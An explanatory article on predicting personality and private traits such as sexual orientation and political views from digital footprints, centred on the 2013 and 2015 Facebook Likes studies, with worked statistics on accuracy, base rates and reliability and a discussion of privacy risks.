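# Inferring personality and private traits from digital footprints

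## Traits, footprints and measures of accuracy

A digital footprint is any record that a person's behaviour leaves in a digital system, such as a Facebook Like, a post, a photograph, a chat or a log of phone calls. Researchers use these records to estimate what a person is like or keeps private, including broad dimensions of personality, sexual orientation, political views and mood. Psychologists supplied the questionnaires that measure traits and a long literature on how well people judge one another, while computer scientists supplied the statistical models that relate trait scores to large sets of records.

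### The Big Five and the questionnaire

Most studies of personality in this field use the Big Five, five dimensions on which people differ by degree. Someone who talks to a lot of different people at parties scores high on extraversion. Taking time out for others is a sign of agreeableness, and doing chores right away is a sign of conscientiousness. People who get stressed easily score high on neuroticism, and people who have a vivid imagination and like abstract ideas score high on openness. These examples come from a 50-statement questionnaire published by the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of such statements.

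Two of the labels, neuroticism and openness, are misleading. Soto and John (2017), in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, point out that neuroticism means a general tendency towards anxiety, sadness and other negative emotions, not a psychiatric illness. Openness concerns a person's mental life, though non-psychologists often take it to mean sociability. Soto and John renamed both traits in their questionnaire, but the older names remain common.

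Respondents rate how accurately each statement describes them, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate), and each trait has ten statements. Some statements are scored in reverse, so a 5 becomes a 1 and a 4 becomes a 2. Agreeing with "Have little to say", for example, lowers the extraversion score. The ten numbers add up to a total between 10 and 50. The reversed statements guard against yea-saying, some people's habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire puts to them. The habit cancels out when a scale has equal numbers of direct and reversed statements, as the IPIP's extraversion scale does. The instructions also ask respondents to describe themselves in relation to people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age. The score therefore reflects how people see themselves relative to acquaintances, unlike a physical measurement such as height.

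Every later case uses two statistics to describe how good such a score is. The correlation, r, measures the strength of the linear relation between two measures. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no linear relation. As a rough guide, if both measures follow a bell curve and r is 0.40, then in about 63 of 100 random pairs of people, the person who is higher on the first measure is also higher on the second, compared with 50 expected by chance.

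Reliability is the consistency of a test. Researchers often report it as the correlation between two sittings, where a value of 0.90 means that people keep nearly the same order. Cronbach's alpha needs only one sitting and measures how strongly answers within a scale correlate. Longer questionnaires are usually more reliable. In *Improving the effectiveness of performance feedback by considering personality traits*, a 100-statement test had alphas between 0.84 and 0.95. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used a 10-statement test, with two statements per trait, whose alphas ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. Low reliability limits the correlation that any predictor can reach, and the 2015 comparison of Facebook Likes with friends and spouses makes it possible to calculate that limit.

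### Self-report and the view from outside

Nearly every study in this field judges accuracy against self-reports, which are people's own answers to a questionnaire. Self-reports are practical to collect, since a 44-statement questionnaire takes five to ten minutes and thousands of people can fill it in online. Respondents also know thoughts and feelings that nobody else observes.

Self-reports are still imperfect measures of personality traits. Rau, Grosz and Back (2025), in *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions*, note that people can interpret abstract statements differently and may be tempted to choose the answer that flatters them. Following the psychologist David Funder, they hold that several criteria together come closer to the truth than any single one. A good judgment of someone's personality should agree with that person's self-report, agree with other observers'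 judgments, and predict behaviour. Researchers rarely use behaviour as a criterion because data on it are laborious to collect.

Flattery may be the smaller of the two problems. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) covering 33,033 people, compared average self-reports with average ratings by others and found almost no difference. Only strangers rated people noticeably more harshly than those people rated themselves. But averages can match even when the two sources disagree about who is high or low on a trait, so measuring that agreement requires correlations.

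For informant ratings, a friend, partner or relative fills in the questionnaire about the person. In some settings they are the better choice. *External validation of an integrative model of functional impairment*, a study of a form of frontotemporal dementia, relied on informants because the disease often reduces patients' insight into themselves.

*An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) pooled 263 samples with 44,178 people to examine how closely informants' ratings match self-reports. The table gives the average correlations between a self-report and one other person's rating, uncorrected for measurement error.

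| Trait | Family member | Friend | Work colleague | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Agreeableness | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Neuroticism (rated as emotional stability) | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Strangers judge personality only slightly better than chance, and they are most accurate on extraversion, which shows in behaviour. The gap in accuracy between family and strangers is widest for neuroticism, which is largely a matter of inner states. Closeness matters more than frequent contact, since colleagues see a person every working day but their accuracy is nearer to that of strangers than to that of friends.

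*Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* traces experiments on strangers' first impressions back to the late 1960s, when subjects judged people from photographs, voice recordings or short clips. It gives a range of 0.25 to 0.65 for the match between first impressions and self-reports on extraversion and conscientiousness. The pooled figures in the table are lower, probably in part because of differences in method. Many such experiments average the ratings of several strangers, which evens out individual quirks, whereas Connelly and Ones adjusted their figures to a single rater.

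Strangers also agree with one another more than they agree with the person they are judging. Two strangers' ratings of extraversion correlated at 0.40, against 0.22 with the self-report. For emotional stability, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.08. Connelly and Ones caution that observers may agree because they share a stereotype, and the same caution applies to a statistical model trained on human impressions. Strangers who had only text or electronic communication to go on agreed less about extraversion. Their ratings correlated at 0.23, against 0.48 for those who could see and hear the person doing something, although the 0.23 comes from four samples with 243 people in all.

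Connelly and Ones also found that other people's ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did. A model that matched self-reports perfectly could therefore still predict someone's job performance less accurately than ratings from a few acquaintances well placed to judge.

### The common recipe

Nearly all studies that predict traits from footprints follow the same four steps. Zhu and colleagues followed them in a recent study of interviews recorded for research. These interviews are not footprints in the everyday sense, but the procedure is the same for Likes or posts.

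1. *Collect the footprints.* Zhu and colleagues pooled interview transcripts from 518 adults in five earlier studies of adjustment to stress. The speakers included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recruited after an injury or traumatic event, and first-year students. The average transcript ran to 2,955 words.
2. *Attach questionnaire scores.* Each participant had also filled in the 10-statement Big Five test.
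3. *Fit a model.* In one of several methods they compared, software turned each transcript into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its content, known as an embedding. A regression then found the weights on those numbers that best reproduced the scores of 414 participants.
4. *Test it on people left out.* The researchers applied the weights to the remaining 104 participants and compared the predictions with the self-reports. The correlation was 0.57 for conscientiousness, 0.53 for agreeableness, 0.25 for both extraversion and neuroticism, and 0.06 for openness.

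The last step is indispensable because a model with thousands of adjustable weights can memorise the people it was fitted on, so its accuracy on them doesn't show how well it predicts the traits of others. Testing on people left out of the training is called cross-validation. In its fuller form, researchers divide the sample into, say, ten parts and use each part once as the test group, so that every person gets a prediction from a model fitted without them. Zhu and colleagues used a single split, which they name as a limitation. With 104 people in the test, a correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.06 and 0.42. Another sign of instability is that, with a smaller embedding, the average correlation across the five traits fell from 0.31 to 0.27 as the training group grew from 82 people to 414, although more training data would be expected to raise it.

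Cross-validation is also limited because, however many splits are used, it usually tests a model on people from the same sample it was trained on. In this sample, the interviewers asked firefighters about firefighting and other groups about other experiences. A model could identify the group from the subject matter and predict that group's average score without learning anything about the individual. A proxy cue is a feature that is associated with a trait in one dataset but isn't part of the trait. It raises accuracy within that sample but may not help in others.

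### Traits that come as yes or no

Personality scores run along a scale, but many private traits are recorded as two groups, such as supporters of one party or another. For these, researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person with the trait than to a random person without it. Guessing yields an AUC of 0.5. A model with an AUC of 0.80 ranks the two people correctly in 80% of such pairs.

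The AUC is easy to misinterpret because it describes a test in which the model always compares one person who has the trait with one who doesn't. In practice, someone has a list of people and wants to know which of them have the trait. The answer then depends on the base rate, which is the share of the population that has the trait. The positive predictive value is the share of the people flagged by the model who have the trait. If a model flags 100 people and 20 of them have it, the value is 20 per cent. When a trait is rare, false alarms from the large majority without it can outnumber the correct hits even at a high AUC, as a worked calculation for the 2013 study of Facebook Likes shows.

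### Prediction without a training set

Until recently, anyone who wanted to predict traits needed all four steps. The second took the most effort because hundreds or thousands of people had to be persuaded to fill in a questionnaire and hand over their records. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have removed that requirement. In zero-shot use, the user gives the model a text and asks for a judgment, without training it on labelled examples of the task. Labelled data are then needed only to check how accurate the judgments are, and users can skip that check.

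Zhu and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, asking it to score each trait from 1 to 5. The scores correlated poorly with self-report, from −0.09 for extraversion to 0.16 for conscientiousness, and instructing the model to reason step by step before scoring made almost no difference. For conscientiousness and agreeableness, the scores were off by more than 1.4 points on average, a large error on a scale only four points wide. This kind of error may not show up in a correlation, because a model that rates everybody one point too high still ranks them in the same order.

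The results changed when the researchers fine-tuned another small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, by training it further on labelled examples. In two separate runs, correlations were 0.69 and 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 both times for agreeableness. Extraversion was 0.39 in one run and 0.17 in the other, and openness was slightly below zero in both. The correlations for conscientiousness and agreeableness are well above what a family member typically achieves. However, they come from the same single split and the same mixed sample as the embedding results, and they need to be confirmed in a new group of people.

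The weak zero-shot result is too narrow a basis for judging language models in general. Zhu and colleagues cite work in which models reached moderate agreement with self-reports from spontaneous narratives and video diaries, where people choose their own subjects. The weak result also came from a small 2025 model, so it can't be assumed to hold for the strongest models of 2026.

### Three questions for every case

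A high correlation with self-reports shows that a model can predict how people describe themselves, and Zhu and colleagues claim no more than that. Other studies compare their predictions with friends' ratings, a field in an online profile, or something the person later did. These measures can give different results for the same person, so a correlation of 0.40 with one is not directly comparable to a correlation of 0.40 with another.

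Studies should at least measure a model's accuracy on people from the same sample who were held out of training. A harder test is transfer, the model's accuracy on a platform, population or period other than the one it was trained on. Most practical uses depend on transfer.

A prediction that correlates at 0.30 with a trait ranks about 60 of 100 random pairs of people in the right order. An advertiser choosing among a million recipients can profit from that small an advantage, because each error costs little and the gains add up. It is of little use to an employer deciding on one applicant, and the applicant is the one harmed by a wrong guess.

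## Facebook Likes and private attributes, 2013

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) applied the four-step recipe to Facebook Likes, one of the simplest digital footprints. Users click Like to endorse something on the site, such as a photo, a friend's update, or the page of a brand or musician. The researchers used only Likes, which were public by default at the time, to estimate twenty attributes, including age, sexual orientation, drug use and whether a person's parents had separated. They also argued that similar predictions should be possible well beyond Facebook, because Likes resemble search queries, browsing histories and card purchases, which many companies and governments can see.

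### The myPersonality app

The data came from myPersonality, a Facebook app that ran from 2007 to 2012. David Stillwell launched it as a graduate student. Users took psychological tests and saw their scores immediately. Michal Kosinski told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) that Stillwell began by inviting 150 of his Facebook friends, and that the app had attracted 6 million participants four years later. According to the Psychometrics Centre at the University of Cambridge, where Stillwell later worked, around 40% of test-takers also agreed to share data from their Facebook profiles. The profile fields included Likes, date of birth, relationship status, religion, political views and sexuality (Stillwell, 2018).

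Respondents received only feedback in return for taking part. Stillwell describes them as honest and motivated, and rates the data as better than what psychologists collect in the laboratory. His description of the respondents is plausible, since someone who takes a test to learn their own score has little reason to falsify the answers. But the same incentive attracts people who enjoy personality tests, and the respondents were not a random sample of the population.

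The collection itself later became a privacy problem. Almost 200 researchers had used the data by 2015. Stillwell and Kosinski stopped sharing it in April 2018 and, on the *myPersonality Project website*, cited the burden of vetting projects and complying with regulations. Facebook suspended the app the same month. *New Scientist* then found that the data had been open to anyone on the web for four years, according to The Week's *Another Facebook data leak exposed sensitive information on 3 million users*. Facebook banned the app that August and said it had gathered the profile information of about four million people, according to Fortune (2018). It also accused the app's makers of refusing an audit and of sharing data with few protections. Stillwell rejected the allegations of misuse, KQED reported.

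### Labels for 58,466 people

The 2013 study had 58,466 volunteers from the United States. Their average age was 25.6, and 62% were women. The labels (the known answers for each attribute) varied in quality.

Personality scores came from a 20-statement version of the IPIP questionnaire, which 54,373 of the volunteers had completed. Intelligence scores came from 1,350 people who had taken Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, a visual pattern-completion test, and life satisfaction scores came from 2,340 who had filled in a questionnaire. Answers about alcohol, cigarettes, drugs and parental separation came from online surveys, with 766 to 1,211 respondents per topic. For ethnicity, the researchers assigned 7,000 randomly selected users to groups based on their appearance in profile pictures.

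The labels for religion and politics came from profile fields. The study describes the political label both as liberal versus conservative and as Democrat versus Republican, although these divisions do not match exactly.

The researchers took users' sexual orientation from the "Interested in" field of their Facebook profiles. They labelled users as homosexual if they listed only people of their own sex, and as heterosexual if they listed the opposite sex. By this definition, 4.3% of the men and 2.4% of the women were homosexual. The labels depended on what users chose to state, so a gay man who left the field blank had no label, and one who entered "women" was labelled heterosexual. The researchers therefore could not measure how accurate their predictions were for men who conceal their orientation. These men have the most to lose from such a model, and they may also avoid the pages that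 openly gay men like.

### From 55,814 Likes to 100 numbers

The volunteers had liked 55,814 different things. Each volunteer had 170 Likes on average, though half the volunteers had 68 or fewer. Kosinski and colleagues arranged the data as a table with one row per user and one column per Like, with a 1 where the user had liked the item and a 0 elsewhere. Only about 0.3% of the cells contain a 1. A regression fitted directly to this table would have to estimate 55,814 weights, and for intelligence it would have data from only 1,350 people.

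The researchers first shrank the table using singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard procedure that replaces many columns with a few new ones called components. An invented table with five users and four pages from the study shows how it works.

| | The Colbert Report | Science | Harley-Davidson | Lady Antebellum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cara | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
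| Dan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Eve | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

SVD gives every page a weight on each component. Rounded to one decimal, the weights on the first component are 0.8 for The Colbert Report, 0.6 for Science and 0 for the other two pages. On the second, they are 0.7 each for Harley-Davidson and Lady Antebellum and 0 for the other two. A user's score on a component is the sum of the weights of the pages they like, so each user is now described by two numbers instead of four. Ana and Ben score 1.4 on the first component and 0 on the second, Cara scores 0.8 and 0, and Dan and Eve score 0 and 1.4.

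Multiplying the scores by the weights gives an approximation of the original table, and SVD finds the weights that make this approximation as close as possible for a given number of components. Cara's approximated row contains 0.6 for The Colbert Report and 0.5 for Science, a page she never liked, because the other people who like The Colbert Report also like Science. Two users can therefore appear similar without sharing any Likes. Each component also has a singular value, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. The two components above have values of 2.1 and 2.0. A third, which mostly records how Cara differs from Ana and Ben, has a value of 0.7, so dropping it loses little.

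Kosinski and colleagues kept the 100 components with the largest singular values. For attributes on a scale, such as age, they then fitted a linear regression:

age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

C₁ to C₁₀₀ are a person's component scores, and the regression estimates the constant α and the weights β. For attributes with two groups, the researchers used logistic regression, which converts a similar weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. They tested both kinds of model by 10-fold cross-validation. The decomposition needs no trait labels, so it could use all 58,466 users even though only 766 had answered the question about their parents. The researchers kept only 30 components for that question, drug use and sexual orientation because fewer people had labels for these attributes, and a model with fewer weights is less likely to overfit a small sample.

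### Accuracy by attribute

The table gives the AUCs for attributes with two groups, along with the make-up of the sample.

| Attribute | AUC | Make-up of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| African American or white | 0.95 | 14% and 73%, the rest other groups |
| Male or female | 0.93 | 62% female |
| Gay or straight, men | 0.88 | 4.3% gay |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 | 65% liberal |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 | 90% Christian |
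| Gay or straight, women | 0.75 | 2.4% gay |
| Relationship status; use of cigarettes, alcohol or drugs | 0.65 to 0.73 | 49% single; 30% smoke, 50% drink, 21% take drugs |
| Parents together until the user was 21 | 0.60 | 56% together |

Kosinski and colleagues suggest that relationship status was harder to predict because it changes, while Likes accumulate over a long period. Predictions of parental separation were the least accurate, only a little better than guessing, though the researchers found it remarkable that Likes could predict it at all.

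Among attributes measured on a scale, age was the easiest to predict, with a correlation of 0.75. Assuming bell-curve distributions, a model with that correlation puts about 77 of 100 random pairs of people in the right order. The density of connections among a user's Facebook friends (0.52) and the number of friends (0.47) came next. Openness reached 0.43, which the researchers noted was close to the questionnaire's retest correlation of 0.50. Extraversion reached 0.40, intelligence 0.39, and the other three personality traits about 0.30. Satisfaction with life was last at 0.17, which puts only about 55 of 100 pairs in the right order. The researchers' explanation was that the questionnaire partly measures passing mood, which Likes accumulated over a long time cannot reflect.

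These figures are averages over people with between one and 700 Likes. To test how the amount of data affects accuracy, the researchers ran the models on random subsets of Likes from 500 users who each had at least 300. Even a single random Like gave some accuracy for gender, age and openness. More Likes improved the predictions, but each addition helped less than the one before.

### Which Likes carried the information

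Less than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, such as "Being Gay" or the No H8 Campaign for same-sex marriage, so the model mostly could not rely on such Likes to predict sexual orientation. Instead, it combined Likes of many popular pages that each carried only a little information. For example, liking Britney Spears or *Desperate Housewives* was moderately indicative of being gay. Someone who avoids every explicit page may therefore still be predictable, and has no practical way of knowing which harmless-looking Likes contribute to the prediction.

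A single Like can be associated with several attributes. Users who liked Hello Kitty, for example, scored above average on openness and below average on conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. They were also more likely to be African American and to hold Democratic views.

The best predictors of high intelligence included "Thunderstorms", "Science" and "Curly Fries". Kosinski and colleagues concede that curly fries have no obvious connection with intelligence. Such a Like is a proxy cue, and it may have spread among a particular group of users for reasons unrelated to the trait. The link could also be accidental, because when tens of thousands of pages are compared with the test scores of 1,350 people, some will correlate with the scores by chance. Cross-validation protects the overall correlation of 0.39 from this problem, but not a list of striking examples.

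### What "88% of cases" means

According to the study's summary, the model correctly discriminates between homosexual and heterosexual men "in 88% of cases". This figure is an AUC, so each "case" is a pair of one gay and one straight man, and the gay man gets the higher score in 88% of such pairs. Many people would instead conclude that the model classifies 88 of 100 men correctly. Discover magazine reported that the algorithm could predict sexual orientation, religion and political party with over 80% accuracy.

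In a hypothetical group of 10,000 men, 4.3%, or 430, are gay by the study's label. If the model's scores follow a bell curve of equal spread among gay and straight men, an AUC of 0.88 means that the gay men's average score is 1.66 standard deviations above the straight men's. Someone using the model has to pick a threshold and flag every man who scores above it. A threshold that wrongly flags 10% of straight men is 1.28 standard deviations above their average. That is 0.38 below the gay men's average, so about 65% of gay men are flagged.

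The model thus flags 279 of the 430 gay men and 957 of the 9,570 straight men. About 23% of the 1,236 flagged men are gay (the positive predictive value), so more than three out of four flags are wrong. Overall, the model classifies 89% of the 10,000 men correctly. A rule that flags nobody would classify 95.7% of them correctly but would find none of the gay men.

A stricter threshold makes the list more reliable, but it misses more people.

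| False alarms among straight men | Gay men flagged (of 430) | Straight men flagged (of 9,570) | Share of flagged men who are gay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 341 | 1,914 | 15% |
| 10% | 279 | 957 | 23% |
| 1% | 109 | 96 | 53% |
| 0.1% | 33 | 10 | 77% |

The last two rows are the least certain because they depend on the extreme ends of the curves, where real scores may not follow the assumed shape.

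The base rate can matter more than the AUC. For women, the AUC was 0.75 and the base rate was 2.4%. By the same calculation, if the model wrongly flags 10% of the women who aren't gay, only 8% of the women it flags are gay. Political views had an AUC of 0.85, lower than male orientation, but 65% of the people who stated their politics were liberal. If the model wrongly flags 10% of the conservatives in that group, about 91% of the people it flags as liberal are liberal.

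Advertisers can profit from a guess even if it is usually wrong about the individual. In the example, 23% of the flagged men are gay, against 4.3% of men picked at random, so an advertisement shown to flagged men reaches a gay man about five times as often. Personality guesses are also weak, but in three field experiments described in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, advertisements matched to people's extraversion or openness led to up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

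The low hit rate does little to protect the people on the list. Where the police prosecute homosexuality, a list of 1,236 names would expose 279 gay men and bring suspicion on 957 others. Kosinski and colleagues warn that such predictions, even if incorrect, could threaten a person's well-being, freedom or life. They cite an American retail chain that used shopping records to infer which customers were pregnant and sent them special offers. A mistaken voucher for prenatal vitamins would do most women no harm, but a voucher could endanger an unmarried woman whose family considers such a pregnancy unacceptable, whether or not she was pregnant.

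### Are the 2013 accuracies typical?

The 2013 results for personality are similar to those of other studies. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) pooled studies from several platforms and found average correlations between 0.29 for agreeableness and 0.40 for extraversion. Some of those studies had only correlated a single indicator with a trait and had built no predictive model. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) excluded such studies and pooled the 23 Facebook studies that remained. The average correlation was 0.34, and the 2013 results are close to the pooled value for every trait.

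| Trait | Likes, 2013 | Pooled Facebook studies, 2020 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.38 (0.29 to 0.47) |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.39 (0.30 to 0.48) |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.34 (0.24 to 0.43) |
| Neuroticism | 0.30 | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.42) |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.38) |

This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because 17 of the 23 studies, including the 2013 one, used data from the myPersonality app. They show that other methods, applied to users of the same app, reach roughly similar accuracy on average. Only four studies used datasets entirely their own, with between 62 and 565 participants and correlations from −0.16 to 0.77. Marengo and Montag found that the source of the data explained almost none of the variation between results, but their comparison had little chance of detecting a difference because one source dominated and the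 others were few and small.

Results also varied widely within the myPersonality data. Markovikj and colleagues (2013) obtained correlations of 0.59 to 0.71 from 250 people without cross-validation, while Nave and colleagues (2018) obtained 0.17 to 0.30 with a cross-validated model of Likes from 21,929 people. The first model was not tested on new people, so overfitting probably explains much of its higher correlations. Across all 23 studies, though, Marengo and Montag found no significant difference between studies with and without cross-validation.

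Models did better when they combined several types of footprint, or when they included demographic facts such as age and gender. Average personality scores differ by age and gender, and Likes predict both very well, so some of the 2013 accuracy for personality may come from identifying a user as, for example, a young woman and assigning her the scores typical of young women.

Marengo and Montag conclude that the predictions are too weak for assessing individuals but may be useful for describing groups. For comparison, they note that two short questionnaires for the same trait typically correlate at about 0.75. Later work has not raised the average correlation. *Digital data and personality* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 studies that used social media, smartphones and other sources, reports 0.30. It also pooled human judgments separately and found higher correlations, from 0.38 for neuroticism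 to 0.57 for openness, but those judges rated different people using different material.

All three meta-analyses cover the Big Five, so they can't be used to check the AUCs for ethnicity, sexual orientation or party. There is related evidence for income, which many people also keep private. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, studied 2,623 Americans whose incomes were representative of the country. Likes and status updates predicted income with a correlation of up to 0.43, about the same as for openness in 2013. Adding the Facebook data to a range of socio-demographic variables explained a further 6 to 16% of the variation in income.

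## Facebook Likes against friends and spouses, 2015

A correlation of 0.40 with a questionnaire is hard to interpret without knowing how well people who know the respondents do on the same task. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) used data from the myPersonality app to compare predictions from Facebook Likes with such people's judgments. Averaged across the five traits, the predictions correlated with self-reports at 0.56, and judgments by a Facebook friend at 0.49. In a University of Cambridge press release, lead author Wu Youyou described future machines that infer people's psychological traits and react accordingly, and compared them with the film *Her*.

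### The model and the friends

The 86,220 volunteers had filled in a 100-statement version of the IPIP questionnaire, five times as long as the version in the 2013 study. The researchers had Likes for 70,520 of them. Each page received its own weight in a linear regression:

predicted score = α + β₁L₁ + β₂L₂ + … + βₘLₘ

Lⱼ is 1 if the person likes page j and 0 otherwise. With so many pages, an ordinary regression would overfit. The researchers therefore used LASSO, a form of regression that chooses the weights that minimise

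(sum of squared errors) + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₘ|)

The second term penalizes every nonzero weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A page keeps its weight only if it reduces the errors by more than it adds to the penalty, so many pages end up with a weight of exactly zero. The 2013 study instead compressed the pages into 100 components. Both studies used 10-fold cross-validation.

The friends filled in a much shorter form about the volunteer, with 10 statements, two per trait. The researchers used one friend's judgment of each of 17,622 volunteers to compare friends with the model. For 14,410 volunteers, they had judgments from two friends, which they used to measure how well friends agree with each other.

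### The size of the lead

If two measures follow a bell curve together, a correlation of r puts the following share of random pairs of people in the right order:

share = ½ + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of 0.56 gives 69% and 0.49 gives 66%. The model therefore gains about three pairs in a hundred over a friend.

One of the paper's peer reviewers also considered the computer's lead real but small. The reviewer converted the correlations to percentages differently in *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?*, a blog post from Hogan Assessments, a company that sells personality tests. According to the post, if people place themselves above the median on a trait, friends agree 74.5% of the time and the computer 78%. That conversion adds half the correlation to 50%, which suits traits that come in two equal categories. For bell-curve scores, the formula above gives the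 rate of agreement about the median, which is again 66% for friends and 69% for the computer.

The best-known result concerns the number of Likes the model needed to overtake different kinds of human judge, as Stanford News (2015) reported.

| Human judge | Likes needed |
|---|---|
| Work colleague | 10 |
| Friend or roommate | 70 |
| Family member | 150 |
| Spouse | 300 |

The human accuracies used for this table came from a 2007 meta-analysis by Connolly, Kavanagh and Viswesvaran, so the model and the spouses judged different people. The friends in the 2015 study were somewhat more accurate than those in the meta-analysis, and the model needed about 100 Likes to match them.

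The researchers estimated that the average Facebook user had about 227 Likes and wrote that artificial intelligence "has a potential to know us better than our closest companions do". But the table shows that the model needs 300 Likes to match a spouse. At 227 Likes, its expected accuracy is 0.56, compared with 0.58 for the average spouse in the meta-analysis, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Half the volunteers in the 2013 study had 68 Likes or fewer, about the number at which the model is only as accurate as a friend.

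### Agreement between judges

Two judges who agree are more likely to be right, so Youyou and colleagues also measured agreement between judges of the same kind. Ratings by two friends of the same volunteer correlated at 0.38. For the computer comparison, the researchers randomly split each volunteer's Likes into two halves and built a separate model for each half. The two models' predictions correlated at 0.62.

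This test favours the computer because both models used the same method, learned from the same questionnaire and drew on random halves of one person's Likes. Two friends may know the volunteer from different settings, such as school and work, and see different behaviour. Agreement can also come from a shared mistake, as with strangers' first impressions.

Disagreement between friends can even be useful, because it suggests that each knows something the other doesn't. If two friends are equally accurate, the average of their judgments correlates with the self-report at

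r / √((1 + a) / 2)

where r is one friend's correlation with the self-report and a is the agreement between the two friends. With 0.49 and 0.38, the result is 0.59. Two friends together would therefore do slightly better than the model, and three would reach about 0.64. The headline comparison holds for one friend at a time.

### Predicting other facts about people

The researchers also used the personality scores to predict 13 other facts about the volunteers, including substance use, political attitudes and physical health. Scores from Likes predicted all of these except life satisfaction better than friends' ratings did. They also predicted substance use, field of study, Facebook activity and the size of the friendship network better than the volunteers' own questionnaire answers did.

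The last result is the paper's best evidence that a model can detect something the questionnaire misses. Volunteers reported most of these facts themselves, which should have favored their self-reported personality.

It doesn't follow that the model measured personality better. Likes contain direct information about many of the same facts, as the 2013 predictions of drug use, age and gender showed. A "conscientiousness" score built from Likes can include some of this information, so it may predict drug use partly by identifying young men, or fans of certain music, rather than careless people. Two of the four facts also describe behaviour on Facebook, which is where the Likes come from.

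### The reliability ceiling

All of these correlations depend on how well the questionnaires measure. A score X consists of a stable part T, which is the respondent's lasting level on whatever the scale measures, and an error E from passing mood, haste or an odd reading of a statement. Reliability is the share of the variation in X that comes from T. A prediction Y likewise has a stable part U and an error F. If the errors are random, they are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, so any correlation between X and Y comes from T and U:

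r(X, Y) = r(T, U) × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Since r(T, U) cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities (the reliability ceiling). Dividing an observed correlation by its ceiling estimates r(T, U), the correlation that would remain without measurement error. Psychologists call this correction for attenuation.

The formula also explains why researchers can estimate a test's reliability from its retest correlation. Two sittings of the same test have the same stable part and the same reliability, so their correlation is √(reliability × reliability), which equals the reliability.

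### Was the 2013 model as good as the test?

In the 2013 study, the correlation for openness was 0.43, close to the questionnaire's retest correlation of 0.50. Kosinski and colleagues concluded that a user's Likes are "roughly as informative" about openness as the user's test score.

An error-free prediction of openness could correlate at most √0.50, or 0.71, with scores from one sitting. This ceiling is higher than the 0.50 correlation between two sittings because both sittings contain error, while the prediction would be limited only by the error in one. Dividing 0.43 by 0.71 gives a corrected correlation of 0.61 between the prediction and error-free openness.

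The claim is right for one task, predicting how a user will score the next time they take the same short test. The user's Likes predict that score almost as well as their earlier score does.

As a description of how well Likes measure openness, it flatters the model, because the test was unusually weak. Twenty statements for five traits leave only four for openness. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates what happens to reliability when a test becomes k times as long, provided that the new statements are as good as the old ones:

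new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

With k = 5 and an old reliability of 0.50, the new reliability is 2.5 / 3, or 0.83. The longer test in this example is the same length as the 100-statement questionnaire. The estimate is realistic, because *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84 for openness on that questionnaire among Facebook users, although alpha is not a retest correlation.

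The same predictions from the same Likes would correlate with the longer test at 0.61 × √0.83, or just over 0.55. The model would appear to have improved, though only the test had changed. But two sittings of the longer test would correlate at 0.83, so the prediction would reach two-thirds of the correlation between sittings, compared with 86% for the short test.

The difference is clearest when all three are compared with error-free openness.

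| Source of the score | Correlation with error-free openness | Random pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Test with 4 statements on openness | 0.71 | 75% |
| Facebook Likes | 0.61 | 71% |
| Test with 20 statements on openness | 0.91 | 87% |

The model also did best on openness. For the other traits, the 2013 accuracies were roughly half the retest correlations. For example, a trait with a prediction accuracy of 0.30 and a retest correlation of 0.60 has a corrected correlation of 0.39.

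If some users' openness really changed between sittings, the retest correlation understates the test's reliability and 0.61 is too high. The correction also doesn't remove errors that people repeat. If someone describes herself too favorably at every sitting, her T is too favorable as well, so "error-free" here means a perfectly consistent self-description, which can still be wrong.

### Corrected figures and the short form

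Youyou and colleagues corrected their results for attenuation. The comparison figures from the 2007 meta-analysis were also corrected, and *In Your Eyes Only?* (Rohrer, Egloff and colleagues, 2017) cites them as ranging from 0.46 for agreeableness to 0.62 for extraversion. The correlations between the scores that people and models actually produce are lower.

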